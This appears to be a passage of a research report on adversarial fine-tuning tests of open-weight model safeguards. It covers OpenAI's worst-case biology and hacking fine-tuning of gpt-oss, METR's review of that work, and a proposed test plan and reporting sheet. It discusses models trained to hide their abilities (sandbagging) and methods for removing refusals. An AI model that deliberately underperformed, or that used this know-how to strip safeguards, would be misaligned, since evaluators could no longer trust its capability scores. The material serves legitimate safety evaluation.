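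Recovery can also happen for the wrong reason. In experiments described in *An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning*, a system prompt told the models to underperform. Training restored their performance because it damaged their ability to follow system prompts in general. The same training might not restore the performance of a model that underperforms without such an instruction.

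Le and colleagues found that their edit worked about as well on models that had learned to underperform through reinforcement learning, without a password, so its success isn't limited to one artificial design. But the direction they had to edit depended on whether a prompt, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning had made the model hide the ability. A direction found in prompted models didn't work on fine-tuned ones. An ability hidden in another way might need a different approach.

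The objection therefore limits what a successful check can prove, but the check is still useful. If an attack recovers only half of an ability from an easily unlocked model, evaluators have good reason to distrust a low score from the same attack on an ordinary model. An attack that recovers the full ability has met a minimum requirement. Evaluators shouldn't use the recovered share to correct other results, for instance by dividing an ordinary model's gain by 0.75, because nothing suggests that the share carries over between models or kinds of hiding.

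For the most relevant check, evaluators lock a copy of the model under test so that it hides its ability in a harmless subject similar to the dangerous one. They can then vary the number and quality of the demonstrations until fine-tuning no longer recovers the ability. If ten expert answers recover it but a thousand answers from a weaker model don't, they know to spend their budget on better demonstrations before they attack the real model.

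## Estimating worst-case capability before a release

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't withdraw them or add safeguards, so it has to estimate beforehand what an attacker could make the model do. The main public example is OpenAI's test of gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models released in August 2025. OpenAI fine-tuned the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and the results contributed to its decision to publish. The model's true maximum capability was unknown, so OpenAI couldn't check its results against it, unlike in tests on models with a hidden ability of known size.

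OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) addresses two questions. The first is whether attackers could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b, which has about 117 billion weights, to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking. The second is whether its release would significantly advance what open-weight models can do in biology. High is a danger level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks. A model reaches it in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats.

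### How OpenAI attacked its own model

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who has expertise in machine learning, can collect specialist data, and has a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. That last assumption depends more on expertise than on money, because training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million GPU-hours, which would cost about $4.2 million at an illustrative $2 an hour, also a seven-figure sum.

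Wallace and colleagues attacked the model with reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying with unsafe prompts. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

For biology, the researchers trained gpt-oss to use a web browser while it reasoned. The training data included public question sets, OpenAI's internal biology data and browsing tasks from its Deep Research product. Early experiments showed that the model lagged furthest behind experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so the researchers had o3, a closed OpenAI model, insert errors into protocols from the internet and trained gpt-oss to find them. The data also contained the WMDP biology and chemistry questions, so they could no longer use WMDP as a test.

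Wallace and colleagues trained the hacking version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player exploits a vulnerable program or breaks a code to find hidden text. The model worked in a terminal with security tools and a browser. The researchers blocked sites that hosted published solutions to keep the model from looking up answers, and saw no cheating. They used a separate set of challenges to decide when to stop training, and kept the professional-level ones for the final test.

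### The biology scores

Four internal tests measured biological ability. Tacit Knowledge has multiple-choice questions on know-how that is hard to find in writing. Gryphon Free Response has long-answer questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. ProtocolQA has questions about what went wrong in a published laboratory protocol, and TroubleshootingBench has similar questions about protocols that experts had used themselves and that are not online. The table gives the percentage scores that Wallace and colleagues report. The other open-weight models had no browser and no extra training.

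| Model | Tacit Knowledge | Gryphon | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, original | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| Refusals removed | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| Refusals removed, browser | 75.4 | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| Refusals removed, browser, biology training | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 68.7 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 74.6 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
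| Qwen3 Thinking | 67.8 | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
| o3, refusals removed, browser | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| Human experts | 80 | 20 | 54 | 36.4 |

Most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding the browser. The biology training added 0.3 to 4.6 points per test. Wallace and colleagues had expected only targeted gains because gpt-oss had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning. But training that was too short or badly configured could have produced the same small gains, and the published results don't show which explanation is right.

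The fine-tuned model scored far above the experts on the Gryphon questions but well below them on both protocol tests. ProtocolQA has only 108 questions, so a score of 28 per cent has a standard error of up to 4.3 points from the choice of questions. The 26-point gap between the model and the experts is much larger than that, but the 1.7-point gain over the original model could easily be noise.

OpenAI's paper and model card contain some inconsistencies. OpenAI writes in the paper that the fine-tuned model beats o3 by one point on Tacit Knowledge, but the scores put o3 ahead by 1.2 points, and OpenAI also ranks o3 first in the model card. In the paper, OpenAI describes the 54 per cent on ProtocolQA as the experts' 80th percentile, but in the model card it describes the same figure as their consensus score.

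SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies risks from biotechnology, also ran four tests of its own. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

### The hacking scores

Fine-tuning helped even less with hacking. Scores on the professional challenges rose slightly, but they stayed within the original model's margin of error and were still 3 percentage points below o3's. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI ran 30 trials of each attack, and 30 failures out of 30 are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 10 per cent.

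Wallace and colleagues say the gain was small partly because the original model never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The browser didn't help either. The trained model ignored it 74 per cent of the time, and browsing produced useful information only 4 per cent of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as misjudging time limits, mishandling tools and giving up too soon.

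To estimate how far repeated attempts could take an attacker, Wallace and colleagues fitted the percentage of challenges solved at least once in $k$ attempts to the curve

$$\text{pass@}k=100\left(1-(1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}\right).$$

Here $p$ is the success rate of a single attempt, and an $\alpha$ below 1 accounts for repeated attempts that fail for the same reason. They estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 per cent of the professional set. That may be practical for someone privately searching open-source code for flaws, but so many attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

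### What the comparison with other models supports

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field. The biology argument relies heavily on a comparison with o3, which OpenAI had already placed below High. If fine-tuned gpt-oss does worse than o3, it should also be below High.

This reasoning depends on the quality of the tests. The fine-tuned model nearly equalled o3 on Tacit Knowledge and Gryphon, so the case rests on its deficits of 11.0 points on ProtocolQA and 6.5 on TroubleshootingBench. Wallace and colleagues used only o3 as their closed-model baseline. A comparison with ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI had treated as High in biology since July 2025, would have shown how far the fine-tuned model was from a system in that category.

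OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with models that an attacker could already download. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out during the testing and changed the result of this comparison on two of the four tests.

| Test | Lead over DeepSeek R1 | Lead over the best of three open models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | 7.0 | 1.1 |
| Gryphon | −2.9 | −5.3 |
| ProtocolQA | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 7.3 | 7.3 |

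The other models had neither the browser nor the malicious training, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss adds. This makes the finding of a small margin more convincing. In the ICLR 2026 version, Wallace and colleagues conclude that the net new harm from the release is limited.

A small margin over the best open model can't show that a release is safe in absolute terms. If ten successive releases each exceeded the best open model by three points, the level would rise by 30 points, even though no single release seemed significant. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend also considering absolute risk.

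### Why reinforcement learning is harder to check

When evaluators fine-tune on fixed answers, a falling loss at least shows that the model is learning those answers. In reinforcement learning, the model has to find good answers by itself. Wallace and colleagues don't describe their algorithm, but a common one makes $n$ attempts $a_1,\dots,a_n$ at a task $x$, gives each a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0, and moves the weights in the direction

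$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i-\bar r)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(a_i\mid x),$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward. Successful attempts become more likely and failed ones less likely. If every attempt fails, all the terms $r_i-\bar r$ are zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

If a model solves a task 5 per cent of the time, 56 per cent of groups of 16 attempts will contain at least one success. This falls to 15 per cent of groups at a success rate of 1 per cent, and to under 2 per cent of groups at a success rate of 0.1 per cent. A flat reward curve can therefore mean either that the model has reached its limit or that it hasn't yet succeeded often enough to learn.

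Training on good demonstrations first can help, as it did with the models that hid their abilities. Wallace and colleagues found that supervised training on successful solutions from a precursor of o3 didn't improve the hacking scores. This makes a lack of early successes a less likely explanation. But the solutions came from high-school and uncategorised challenges, so they may have contained little that helps with professional ones.

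A reward for complying with unsafe requests may also favour answers that are compliant but useless. After OpenAI removed the model's refusals, its ProtocolQA score fell from 26.5 to 22.5 per cent, although it had never refused those questions. The drop may be noise, but it occurred on the test that mattered most, and a stable GPQA score doesn't rule out damage to a narrower skill. The protocol data contained errors that o3 invented, so a model trained on them may learn to spot only o3's kind of mistake. The biology training, which included these data, raised scores by 2.6 points on ProtocolQA and 1.1 on TroubleshootingBench. Both gains are too small to show whether the skill carried over to real mistakes.

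Reinforcement learning also takes far more computation per update than training on fixed answers, since the model must generate every attempt. At 16 attempts each, one pass through 264 hacking challenges would require 4,224 attempts, many with long chains of commands. If a full run cost a million dollars, a budget of five million would pay for five runs across both fields. By comparison, the searches by Hossain and colleagues used 40 trials for one attack on one model. Chance may also affect the results more, because early successes determine what the model tries next. The search over settings for gpt-oss could have used the smaller gpt-oss-20b, which has 21 billion weights.

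### What OpenAI disclosed

Wallace and colleagues do not report the learning rate, number of steps, seeds or number of runs. They say they share only high-level details to avoid helping attackers. This is a fair reason to withhold the training recipe, but the number of runs and the spread of their scores would be little use to an attacker. The paper's confidence intervals leave out the variation between training runs.

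They also don't say whether the scores had levelled off. The published training curve is for the Gryphon questions, where much of the rise comes from the model refusing less often. A curve for ProtocolQA would have been more useful, because a score still rising at the end of training would have weakened the conclusion. They did test whether more computation at answering time helps, and found that taking the most common of several independent answers didn't improve the score on Tacit Knowledge.

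Another limitation was the data, which Wallace and colleagues describe as relatively small and incomplete, with many cryptography puzzles but no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They add that restoring the biology texts that OpenAI filtered out of pretraining might raise the scores further. However, o4-mini, whose pretraining included more biology, had similar biology scores, so an attacker may not easily gain from this.

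The study's lead researcher, Eric Wallace, said it aimed for a rough "upper bound" on possible harms, Infosecurity Magazine reported. In the model card, OpenAI calls its hacking scores likely lower bounds, because better tools or training could raise them. Both can be right, since few attackers in 2025 could have trained the model better than OpenAI, though it may have been capable of more than OpenAI's tests showed.

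### METR's review

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to review the method. METR (2025) saw an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts from tests of a fine-tuned o4-mini. The draft's preliminary results were also for o4-mini, so METR made its recommendations without seeing any results for gpt-oss.

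OpenAI considered only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days. This limit favoured clearer reporting and extra tests over new data or repeated training runs. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent.

| Urgent request from METR | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| Check ProtocolQA more thoroughly | Fixed a version that had overestimated performance and re-ran all models |
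| Train on data more like ProtocolQA | Added the protocols with errors from o3 |
| Show how scores change with more computation at answering time | Published this for one evaluation |
| State the attacker's computing power, expertise and data | Described them in the paper |
| Separate refusals from lack of ability | Reported scores with only the refusals removed |
| Publish clear criteria for High capability | Did not publish them |

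METR counts the first five as implemented and the last as partially addressed, since OpenAI explained why it used ProtocolQA. OpenAI reports adopting nine of METR's 17 recommendations, but the figures in METR's table add up to eight.

The three reviewers made 22 recommendations in total. OpenAI acted on 11 and declined three that the reviewers had marked as urgent. Those three probably came from SecureBio or Kang, because METR considers all its own urgent requests at least partly met.

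- One was to let the model choose the best of several attempts in every evaluation. OpenAI had tried this in part and expected little from doing it everywhere. Its published experiment supports that view for hacking, where the gains were minor, but not for biology.
- Another was to drop ProtocolQA from the danger thresholds because it covers real troubleshooting poorly. OpenAI replied that it provided a safety signal that no other test did.
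- The third was to measure how much an open model could help by answering the questions that closed models refuse. OpenAI said that closed models rarely refused its mostly harmless test questions, so the comparison would reveal little. This leaves open how much gpt-oss would add on openly malicious tasks, which closed models are more likely to refuse.

METR's main remaining concern was the missing criteria for High. It noted that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests and missed it only on ProtocolQA, so that one test could decide how OpenAI classified a model. OpenAI answered that it judges models holistically, also considering threat models and safeguards. It later told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but shared neither the thresholds nor the reasons for them. A holistic judgement may be wiser than a single cut-off, but readers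 can't tell how close 28.2 per cent on ProtocolQA is to the threshold for High, or whether OpenAI changed that threshold after seeing the scores.

After reading the published paper, METR confirmed that OpenAI had improved its method in response to most of the urgent requests. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or the decision to release it. It also did not consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, or cases such as a biology start-up extensively retraining the model and publishing the result. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI approved METR's text before publication. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper, but says this did not change its conclusions.

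### Open-weight releases in 2026

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3.1 Pro, limited the model's hacking ability by removing hacking material from the training corpus and the reinforcement-learning tasks. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81.0 per cent on the company's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version without these measures scored 90.5, so the failure rate doubled from 9.5 to 19 per cent. Moonshot says it aims not to release weights that would extend the absolute frontier of hacking ability. This standard also judges a model by its margin over existing ones, and it is lenient if the frontier includes closed models, because their developers can still monitor users and close accounts.

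Moonshot does not appear to have published an adversarial fine-tuning test of K3.1 Pro. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes the announcement as a launch post rather than a technical report, though unusually frank about the hacking measures. The 81.0 per cent is the score of the model as Moonshot trained it, before any fine-tuning by an attacker. Moonshot is well placed to run the test because it already has the unfiltered version for comparison. It could fine-tune K3.1 Pro on public hacking challenges and measure how much training it takes to bring the score back to the unfiltered version's 90.5 per cent.

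The answer may depend on whether the filtering took place during pretraining or later training. Maier infers that K3.1 Pro has the same base as the earlier Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, K3.1 Pro's weights may still contain whatever K3 learned about hacking in pretraining, and an attacker might need little data to bring it out.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint evaluation by the British and American governments in July, before the model's weights were public. Such a test shows what the developer's version can do, and could serve as a baseline for an adversarial fine-tuning test after the release.

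### How an estimate ages

The weights of gpt-oss stay the same after release, but attackers' tools and training data improve. Many of the 2025 failures on hacking tasks came from poor time management and tool use, which better software around the model might partly correct. Newer models can also write better demonstrations to train on, although training on solutions from o3's precursor had no effect.

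Open-weight models have also moved closer to closed ones in hacking. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that two leading open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at exploiting software flaws. In biology, SecureBio has since run its four benchmarks on a newer model, and a pre-release version set a record on the virology test.

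The maximum capability an attacker can get from gpt-oss can only rise as methods improve, so the absolute estimate from August 2025 becomes less reliable over time. But gpt-oss now adds less to the capability already available from other models, because attackers can download better ones.

When OpenAI later released gpt-oss-safeguard, a set of models fine-tuned from gpt-oss to classify content, it decided that its earlier worst-case results for gpt-oss also applied to them because it had added no biology or hacking data. This is reasonable for estimating the added risk, since anyone who wanted to misuse the new models could already download the originals. Estimating what either set of models could do after an attack today would require new training runs with current attack methods.

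## A full test plan and what to report

Adversarial fine-tuning tests have no standard procedure. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such tests before release. They warn that without standard tests, dangerous abilities can go unnoticed and developers have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that score well.

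The evidence on individual settings supports a procedure with seven steps:

1. State the claim, including the attacker's access, data, methods and budget. Fix the pass threshold and the limit on lost ability, and divide the test prompts into a search set and a reporting set.
2. Check that the attack program works on models whose safeguards are known to be removable.
3. Use short pilot runs to find the usable learning rates for each model.
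4. Search over the remaining settings, with more trials on the models that resist.
5. Train the strongest configurations for longer than the claim requires.
6. Repeat them with new seeds and a second program, and score the results on the reporting set.
7. Apply the checks below and write the verdict.

### When a failed attack counts as evidence

Evaluators have to rule out other reasons an attack could have failed before they treat the failure as evidence that the safeguard works. Each check in the table addresses one of those reasons. The numerical limits are suggested working values, since researchers haven't agreed on any.

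| Check | Condition | What to do if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The attack works on a control | It passes the threshold on the undefended reference in at least four of five runs | Look for faults in the code, the data and the loss calculation |
| The loss falls | It has no unexplained jump in the first 50 steps and ends lower on held-out attack data | Lengthen the warmup, clip the gradients or change the peak learning rate |
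| General ability survives | The model keeps 90 per cent of its pre-attack score and stays above guessing | Lower the learning rate or shorten the run |
| The best setting lies inside the range | Values on both sides do worse, except at natural limits such as a warmup of zero | Extend the range |
| More budget changes nothing | Doubling the steps or the trials raises the best score by less than repeated runs differ | Keep doubling, or limit the claim to the budget tested |
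| Repeated runs agree | Five new seeds all stay below the threshold, and the highest is further from it than from the lowest | Add seeds and inspect the early loss |

These conditions come from tests that gave misleading results. RepNoise looked durable when the learning rate was too low, and TAR did when the warmup was too short. Qi and colleagues reversed published results by changing the seed. Hossain and colleagues ran an unconstrained search that selected a broken model, and Zloczower and colleagues saw defences weaken as training continued.

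A failed check makes the result inconclusive because the test may have had little chance of finding a successful attack. Let $p$ be the probability, before the test, that some attack within the claim can remove the safeguard, and $q$ the chance that the test would find such an attack if one exists. If the test finds none, the probability that the safeguard is removable becomes

$$\frac{p(1-q)}{1-pq}.$$

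When $p=0.5$, a thorough test with $q=0.9$ lowers this probability to 9 per cent. A poor test with $q=0.2$ lowers it only to 44 per cent, so the evaluators have learned very little. If they counted that result as a pass, a developer would benefit from commissioning the weakest possible test.

Three situations need more care than the table allows.

If the safeguard removes knowledge, the undefended reference can't serve as the control because it never lost that knowledge. Its WMDP-Bio score is already high before the attack, so evaluators can't use it to tell whether the attack works. They need a model with a weak safeguard instead, such as one treated with ELM. Che and colleagues fully recovered the knowledge that ELM had hidden.

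If every harmfulness score is near zero, the highest may be due to chance, so it is weak evidence of which learning rate is best. Until the scores start to rise, evaluators can compare settings by their loss on held-out attack examples.

Some defences are meant to ruin the model when someone attacks it, so a strict limit on how much ability the attacked model may lose could leave them without a verdict. Evaluators can still credit such a defence if the damage appears at low learning rates as well as high ones and the undefended model keeps its ability in the same runs. In Zloczower and colleagues' study, Qwen3 with the VAA defence lost ability at all three learning rates, which makes an excessive rate a less likely cause. When a defence meets both conditions, evaluators should report that every attack that restored harmful behaviour also damaged the model, and by how much.

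### A worked plan for 500 GPU-hours

In this hypothetical example, a developer has trained an eight-billion-parameter model to keep refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning, and gives evaluators 500 hours on H100 GPUs to test it. The developer claims that the safeguard will withstand an attacker who has the weights and 20,000 harmful examples, and who trains with AdamW for up to 2,000 steps in batches of 64, using either full fine-tuning or LoRA. The safeguard counts as removed if the StrongREJECT score reaches 0.30 and the model keeps 90 per cent of its general ability.

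A 1,000-step attack on a model of this size would take about 0.6 GPU-hours on an H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak speed, based on Qi and colleagues' estimate of the computation. Their profiling tool leaves out some operations, and real runs lose time to loading and communication, so the plan allows 1.5 GPU-hours per 1,000 steps. It allows another 0.25 GPU-hours for scoring each checkpoint.

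| Stage | Runs | Training hours | Scoring hours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Six learning rates, with full training and LoRA, on both models, 200 steps each | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| Search | 120 trials on the defended model and 60 on the reference, averaging 500 steps | 135 | 45 | 180 |
| Long runs | Three configurations on the defended model and one on the reference, each for 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 steps | 42 | 30 | 72 |
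| Repeats | Five new seeds for each of those four configurations, 2,000 steps | 60 | 50 | 110 |
| Second program | Two runs of the strongest configuration, 2,000 steps | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Reserve | Depends on the results | | | 114 |

The defended model gets twice as many trials as the reference because its successful configurations may be rarer. If 2 per cent of configurations break it, 120 random trials have about a 9 per cent chance of missing them all. Each long run and each repeat includes ten scored checkpoints.

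Scoring takes over a third of the planned hours, and evaluators can easily underestimate it. Zloczower and colleagues' attacks, including those on undefended models, took 324,000 training steps, and scoring them required generating more than two million replies. They give no total in GPU-hours because their records of training time leave out some of the time spent generating and judging those replies.

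The next table shows two invented sets of results. In both, every score on the defended model is below the threshold.

| Measurement | Results A | Results B |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended reference, five seeds | 0.80–0.83 | 0.80–0.83 |
| Defended model, strongest configuration, five seeds | 0.16–0.21 | 0.09–0.27 |
| Loss in the first 50 steps | Falls smoothly | Jumps in three of five runs |
| General ability kept | 93–97% | 91–96% |
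| Best learning rate | Third of six | Highest of six |
| Score after 2,000 and 4,000 steps | 0.18 and 0.19 | 0.16 and 0.26 |

Results A meet all the conditions shown. If doubling the number of trials also changes nothing and the second program agrees, the reserve can pay for 20 more seeds of the strongest configuration. If all of them fail too, the 95 per cent upper limit on that configuration's success rate drops from 45 to 11 per cent. Suppose that the highest score in any of these runs is 0.22. The evaluators could then write:

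"In 37 final runs of 2,000 steps, fine-tuning with AdamW on 20,000 harmful examples did not raise harmfulness above 0.22. The undefended model reached at least 0.80. We tested full-parameter training and LoRA, but no other optimizers and no attacks without training."

Results B justify a different statement:

"The test was inconclusive. No run reached 0.30, but harmfulness was still rising at 4,000 steps, the loss was unstable, repeated runs gave different results, and the best learning rate was the highest we tried."

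Here, the evaluators should use the reserve to try higher learning rates with a longer warmup, then longer runs. If one of these produces a usable model that scores 0.60 on the reporting prompts, they can stop and report that the safeguard is removable, despite the earlier instability.

Even Results A are only modestly reassuring, because the attacks tested cost little. At an illustrative $2 per GPU-hour, a 2,000-step attack costs about $6 and the whole test $1,000. Casper and colleagues likewise point out that thousands of steps against real safeguards may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. The report should therefore state the evaluators' total effort as well as the length of each run. It is more useful to know that 500 GPU-hours of searching found no successful attack than that the model survived 2,000 steps, and the total is closer to what a safe's burglary rating certifies.

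### A one-page reporting sheet

The sheet below lists what a reader needs to judge the verdict. The last column marks entries that also appear in Qi and colleagues' checklist or in Casper and colleagues' discussion of tampering tests.

| Entry | What to write | Also raised by |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Purpose of the test, attacker's access, data, methods and budget, pass threshold | Both |
| Model and program | Versions of the weights, attack code and libraries, including default settings | Qi and colleagues |
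| Search | Ranges, number of trials, crashed trials, and the strongest configuration with its warmup in steps | Both |
| Budget | Steps, batch size, tokens, distinct examples and GPU-hours, with a cost curve | Casper and colleagues |
| Controls | Scores of the undefended reference and any model with a known hidden ability | Neither |
| Repeats | The score from every seed, not only the mean | Qi and colleagues |
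| Measurement | Prompt formats, graders and their error rates, general ability, and what a sample of replies looked like | Both |
| Side effects | What the safeguard itself did to the model before any attack | Qi and colleagues |
| Knowledge | For unlearning, the results of fine-tuning on harmless data | Qi and colleagues |
| Checks | Whether each acceptance condition held | Neither |
| Verdict | One sentence, followed by what the evaluators did not test | Qi and colleagues |

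Under Qi and colleagues' checklist, evaluators should repeat attacks with different seeds and report the worst result for the defence, use well-tested attack code, and either cover the whole threat model or narrow the claim. They should also run a broad set of standard benchmarks and be cautious about saying that a model has unlearned something. Broad benchmarks can expose harm that a narrow test misses. Before any attack, the second version of the TAR model fulfilled 32.2 per cent of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, compared with 22.2 per cent for the undefended model, so a defence against one danger had weakened the model's other refusals.

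The checklist tells evaluators to explore the training settings but not how to recognise when they have explored enough. The conditions on the search range and the budget are meant to help them judge this. Qi and colleagues used an undefended model for comparison throughout, but their checklist doesn't require one.

Unlike Qi and colleagues, who give advice, Casper and colleagues pose open problems. They note that evaluators can measure an attack in tokens, steps, computation or effort, which is why the sheet includes several measures. They also note that nobody yet knows which attack configurations are necessary and which are redundant, so any search may waste trials on near-duplicates and miss an important variant. Attacks that don't use fine-tuning add more cases, such as merging the model with another one or quantizing it (storing its weights less precisely). The sheet can't solve these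 problems, but its last entry lists the attacks that remain untested.

The sample of replies can be small. Hossain and colleagues read ten replies from each of several models, before and after a LoRA attack, and sorted them into categories such as direct answers, refusals and incoherent text. Before the attack, the post-trained Qwen3-4B refused five of the ten prompts and gave incoherent answers to the other five. With only an average harmfulness score, all ten replies would have looked like evidence that the safeguard worked.

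### What official guidance requires

The most detailed official text is the European Commission's 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI). Developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, but providers may also show compliance in other ways (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The Commission says the code's safety chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models, so it would probably not cover the eight-billion-weight model in the example. The Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

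The code defines elicitation as technical work that enhances a model's capabilities so that evaluators can measure the full range someone could probably attain. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the requirement in Appendix 3.2 as saying that signatories must use at least state-of-the-art methods, minimise under-elicitation, and match the abilities of potential misusers. Fine-tuning is one example of elicitation, alongside prompt engineering, tools and extra computation when the model answers.

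Other parts of the code support several of the conditions proposed here. Its examples of sound practice include using large samples, keeping test questions out of the training data, inspecting outputs in detail, and rerunning evaluations under different conditions. For risk assessment, "model" also covers advanced versions with few or no safety measures, so a provider can't rely only on tests of the version it releases.

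The code doesn't specify a learning rate, a number of steps or seeds, or a way to tell whether a fine-tuning run worked. It does define one kind of attacker as about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. But that definition concerns outsiders attacking a company's systems, and the code doesn't translate it into a training budget. A provider could therefore run one poorly configured attack and list fine-tuning among its methods, although a regulator could reasonably object that this wasn't state of the art.

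In 2024, the US standards agency NIST published a draft of its voluntary guidance AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. Qi and colleagues cite it as an early sign that policymakers see durable safeguards as a possible way to manage the risks of open-weight models. The guidance is not a protocol for running attacks.

The UK's AI Security Institute describes a checklist for its evaluators covering prompt design, external tools and agent scaffolds (software that lets a model act in several steps). It includes finding and fixing serious failures and trying every prompting technique that might improve performance. A comparable checklist for fine-tuning would need to cover warmup, learning rates and seeds. The institute's researchers also share negative results with one another. This would be just as useful for attack runs, because a list of failed configurations keeps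 the next team from repeating them.

### How much of the attack to publish

Developers and researchers differ widely in what they disclose. Qi and colleagues published their code and the settings of each attack. Hossain and colleagues released a complete toolkit with its search ranges. Zloczower and colleagues give every training setting and say their code release covers the whole process, but they withhold the attacked and defended models and report only aggregate scores. OpenAI described its attacks on gpt-oss in general terms and withheld the settings.

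Publishing models and code lets other researchers find errors. The TAR and RepNoise developers had released theirs, so Qi and colleagues could show that both defences were weaker than reported. They also consulted the developers to confirm that their re-implementations were correct. Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous science of open-weight risk depends on openness about methods and evaluations as well as weights.

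The argument for secrecy is strongest when an attack succeeds on a dangerous model that is already public. In software security, researchers often delay publication so the developer can fix the flaw. Once weights are public, a delay protects only future releases. Secrecy is more useful before release, because the developer can still improve the safeguard or keep the weights private.

Training settings alone probably give an attacker little help, because standard attack code is public and the entire search in the worked example would cost about $360 at $2 per GPU-hour. Specialist training data and the attacked weights are much more sensitive, since the data may be hard to collect and an attacker can use the weights without further work. Publishing the exact test also creates a problem unrelated to misuse, because a developer can tune the next safeguard to withstand that test and little else.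 Evaluators can reduce this risk by keeping some attack configurations private until the developer has finished the model.

Evaluators should publish the configurations of failed attacks in full. Detail matters most when an attack fails, because the meaning of the failure depends on the settings. Publishing them is also fairly safe, since an attacker would learn mainly what not to try. When an attack succeeds in eliciting a dangerous capability, the public report can give the scores, budget, number of trials and general method, while independent reviewers see the exact configuration, data and logs.

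The EU code divides information in a similar way. Providers must keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations for at least ten years and give them to the EU's AI Office on request. When a public summary is necessary, they may leave out details that would undermine their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.
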